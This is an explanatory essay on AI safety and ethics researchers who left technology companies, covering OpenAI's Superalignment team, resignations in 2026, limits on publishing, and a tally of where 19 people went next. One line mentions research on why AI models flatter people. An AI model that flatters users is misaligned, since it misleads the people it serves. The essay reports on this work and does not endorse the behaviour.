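Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut almost all of its machine-learning ethics team within days. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. Kristian Lum, who led research on the team, had been at the University of Pennsylvania before Twitter. She went to the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute and later moved to Google DeepMind.

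Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including philosophers, according to the newsletter Platformer. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and the company laid them off in March 2023. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and its Responsible AI team in 2023.

Most people on these teams seem to have stayed at their companies. Microsoft had moved most of its 30-person ethics team to other teams before the layoffs, and Meta sent most of its Responsible AI staff to work on generative AI. When a company closes an ethics team, its members may be most likely to take another job at the same company.

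These closures are a weaker test of purpose than Gebru's case, because the staff didn't choose to leave. But they left experienced ethics researchers looking for work while technology companies were laying people off. A centre with money and vacancies could have hired several of them.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split the team up and merged it into other teams.

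Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic. A university would have been an odd choice for someone who wanted more computing power. Sutskever didn't criticise OpenAI when he left, and he soon co-founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence.

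Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had made its safety organisation report to a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

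### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig both left their companies on 9 February 2026. Sharma had joined Anthropic two years earlier, straight after his doctorate. His resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, lists experience that would make him a strong candidate for an ethics centre: work on why AI models flatter people, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and how AI assistants could "distort our humanity".

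Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had no job lined up but hoped to write, work as a facilitator and coach, and perhaps take a poetry degree, which might bring him back to a university but not to an AI centre.

Hitzig, an economist and published poet, resigned from OpenAI after two years, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She thought OpenAI might be losing interest in AI's larger effects on society, though she didn't object to all advertising, since models are expensive to run (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Hitzig has a junior fellowship at the Harvard Society of Fellows (Edwards, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, 2026). The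 society gives young scholars about three years to study whatever they like, so she had a great deal of academic freedom waiting for her, though not a permanent job.

The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's, in September. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, rather than on a safety team. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

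Coxon's case is good evidence that pay isn't always decisive. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI, which may have made the decision easier. He was protesting against a race between companies, which a university research job would do little to slow. He announced no new job, and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

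### Limits on publishing

Needing a company's approval for each paper gives some researchers a reason to leave. Researchers whose job is to find faults in the company's products will have trouble getting approval more often than colleagues who work on making the products faster.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, left Google DeepMind in 2025 after seven years. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that approval for papers had become much harder to get, and that he had published only by forcing his papers through the process. He thinks research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal briefs.

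He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new security non-profit that several funders were interested in, and a faculty job, which he considered only "briefly". He chose Anthropic, at first for one year. Its views on publishing safety research seemed to match his, and he had spent more than 20 hours questioning its staff, from the founders to junior researchers. He admitted he had received some special treatment and that other recruits might not get the same assurances.

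Carlini gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic over a university or a non-profit. Most importantly, he could influence the design of the most capable models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs, which is much of a professor's job. Finally, he could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, whereas he would feel obliged to stay at a university or a non-profit for two or three years. When he left Google, he mainly wanted freedom to publish, and he found enough of it at another company.

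Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in October 2024, partly because the company's reviews made it hard to publish on everything he thought important and partly because he wanted to be more independent of the industry. OpenAI disbanded his team, and he founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi worked part-time at Google while he was a professor at the École Polytechnique near Paris, so he had a university job to go to when he left. He wrote a paper warning that large models could leak private data. When Google's reviewers wanted substantial changes, he refused and released it through the École Polytechnique. He then resigned from Google in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons, as The New York Times reported that April.

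Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, though he thought Google had acted responsibly. He was 75 and didn't need another job.

Limits on publishing also leave a researcher with fewer papers to show a university hiring committee, and confidentiality obligations can continue after the job ends. Sharma wanted to share two documents he had written at Anthropic about risk and internal accountability, but his agreements with the company prevented it. A researcher who moves to a centre might have to start again on a different question.

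Some companies have restricted what people can say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the policy. Because of agreements like this, people may not give their full reasons for leaving in public.

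### Criticism from people who stay

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain. They have less reason to leave if they think complaining will work. A company that lets staff criticise it may therefore keep some of the people a university centre would most like to hire.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly backed Coxon while keeping their jobs. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were. Researchers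 who can say such things publicly while working at a company have little to gain from the freedom of speech that professors have.

Worry is widespread among employees of frontier companies. Nolan also reports that in July more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

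If 2 percent of the letter's signatories wanted to move to a university, that would be 26 people, enough to fill two vacancies at each of 13 centres. But the report by Mills is about arguments inside companies, not a wave of resignations. Someone who wants Anthropic to stop training a dangerous model may decide that they can best argue for this from inside the company.

Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If that happened, a researcher who left for a university couldn't even send those models test questions, which outsiders can do with released models. This would give the people most worried about the newest models an even stronger reason to stay.

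### People who went to universities

David Duvenaud, Scott Aaronson and danah boyd all went from companies to universities, but none of them left in protest.

Duvenaud returned to the University of Toronto in October 2024 after a sabbatical at Anthropic. According to his CV, his team of five at Anthropic designed tests that the company needed to keep its published safety commitments. He then co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper which argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems obey their operators, as 80,000 Hours explains. He also kept working with companies after his return, and his CV shows that he advised a start-up for nine months.

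Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, joined OpenAI in 2022 after Sutskever and Leike recruited him. He expected to stay one year but stayed two. He worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30 percent of his time for his university research centre and students, as he explained when he took the job. He was on the Superalignment team when it broke up, but his leave was already due to end that summer.

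Aaronson's reasons for remaining an academic are close to what the optimists would predict. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he never wanted to speak for an organisation instead of himself, censor what he said about his main research problems, or sign an agreement not to criticise a company. As a temporary contractor, he had no shares to lose. He was not bitter about OpenAI, and said the people he met there were "dead serious" about getting AI right.

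Aaronson's return also created jobs for other people. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy gave the university $1.65 million over three years, or $550,000 a year, for his work on AI safety and the theory of computation. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson wrote that he planned to use the money to build a group of students and postdocs, and that two doctoral students were already working with him. A professor who returns with a new interest and a grant may be worth more to a university than a single recruit from a company.

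danah boyd's move to Cornell is the best example of a university hiring someone senior who had no permanent post to return to. After leaving Microsoft Research, boyd became the Geri Gay Professor of Communication at Cornell, according to the Computer History Museum's *danah boyd*. Microsoft Research had let boyd publish throughout, so Cornell could judge boyd's work as it would any academic's. While still at Microsoft, boyd spent a year as a visiting professor at Georgetown, in a role that involved its new Center for Digital Ethics, according to Georgetown University's *Leading Technology and Society Researcher Joins Georgetown for the Year*.

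### A tally of 19 departures

The table counts each person by what they did next. It includes Geoffrey Irving, who left safety work at Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Next step | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another company | Mitchell, Leike, Carlini | 3 |
| Own start-up | Sutskever | 1 |
| Non-profit | Gebru, Hanna, Chowdhury, Kokotajlo, Brundage | 5 |
| Government | Irving | 1 |
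| University post they already held | El Mhamdi, Hitzig, Aaronson, Duvenaud | 4 |
| New university post | Lum, boyd | 2 |
| No new job announced | Hinton, Sharma, Coxon | 3 |

Six of the 19 went to a university, more than went anywhere else. But four of the six already had a post there, so their universities didn't have to recruit them.

Universities did worse with the 11 people who clashed with their company or objected to something it was doing (Gebru, Mitchell, Hanna, Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage, Carlini, El Mhamdi, Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon). None took a new university post. Four went to non-profits, three went to other companies, two kept university posts they already held, and two announced no new job.

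These cases can't be used to estimate what share of leavers go to universities, because they aren't a representative sample. Journalists write about people who resign publicly or run famous teams, so the table may miss the people a typical centre could hire, such as an engineer who quietly leaves a safety team for a postdoc. Famous leavers also find it easier to raise money for their own non-profits. On the other hand, Aaronson, Duvenaud and boyd are in the table only because they went to universities, which makes universities look more popular than they would in an unselected list.

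The table also lists only each person's first move. Lum later returned to industry, and Irving is leaving government to start a non-profit. According to *Reflections on AISI*, he is leaving because he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Personal reasons like these probably play a part in many career decisions that look like statements about AI.

### Why leaving need not lead to a university

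A university solves only some of the problems that make people leave companies. It could have given Carlini freedom to publish, but not influence over the next frontier model. It couldn't have given Leike the computing power he lacked at OpenAI. Sharma seems to have wanted a different kind of life. Of the 11 who clashed with their companies, those who mainly wanted independence, such as Gebru and Brundage, seem the most likely university recruits, but they found they could get that independence by starting non-profits.

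The slow university hiring calendar is another obstacle. In the United States, a foreign worker on the usual skilled visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Someone on that visa whom Twitter laid off in November couldn't wait for a professorship that began the following autumn.

Researchers who have a university post to return to avoid most of these difficulties. They don't need to apply, explain a gap in their publications or persuade a committee that company work counts. That gives universities a good reason to grant leave to professors who want to try working at a company, although some won't come back. Sharma, who went to Anthropic straight from his doctorate, had no post to return to.

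A visiting year could help recruit some researchers. Carlini was put off by advising students and by having to commit for two or three years, so a centre could offer a one-year research post with no students to supervise. Georgetown hosted boyd for a year as a visitor without requiring a resignation from Microsoft, though Cornell eventually made the hire.
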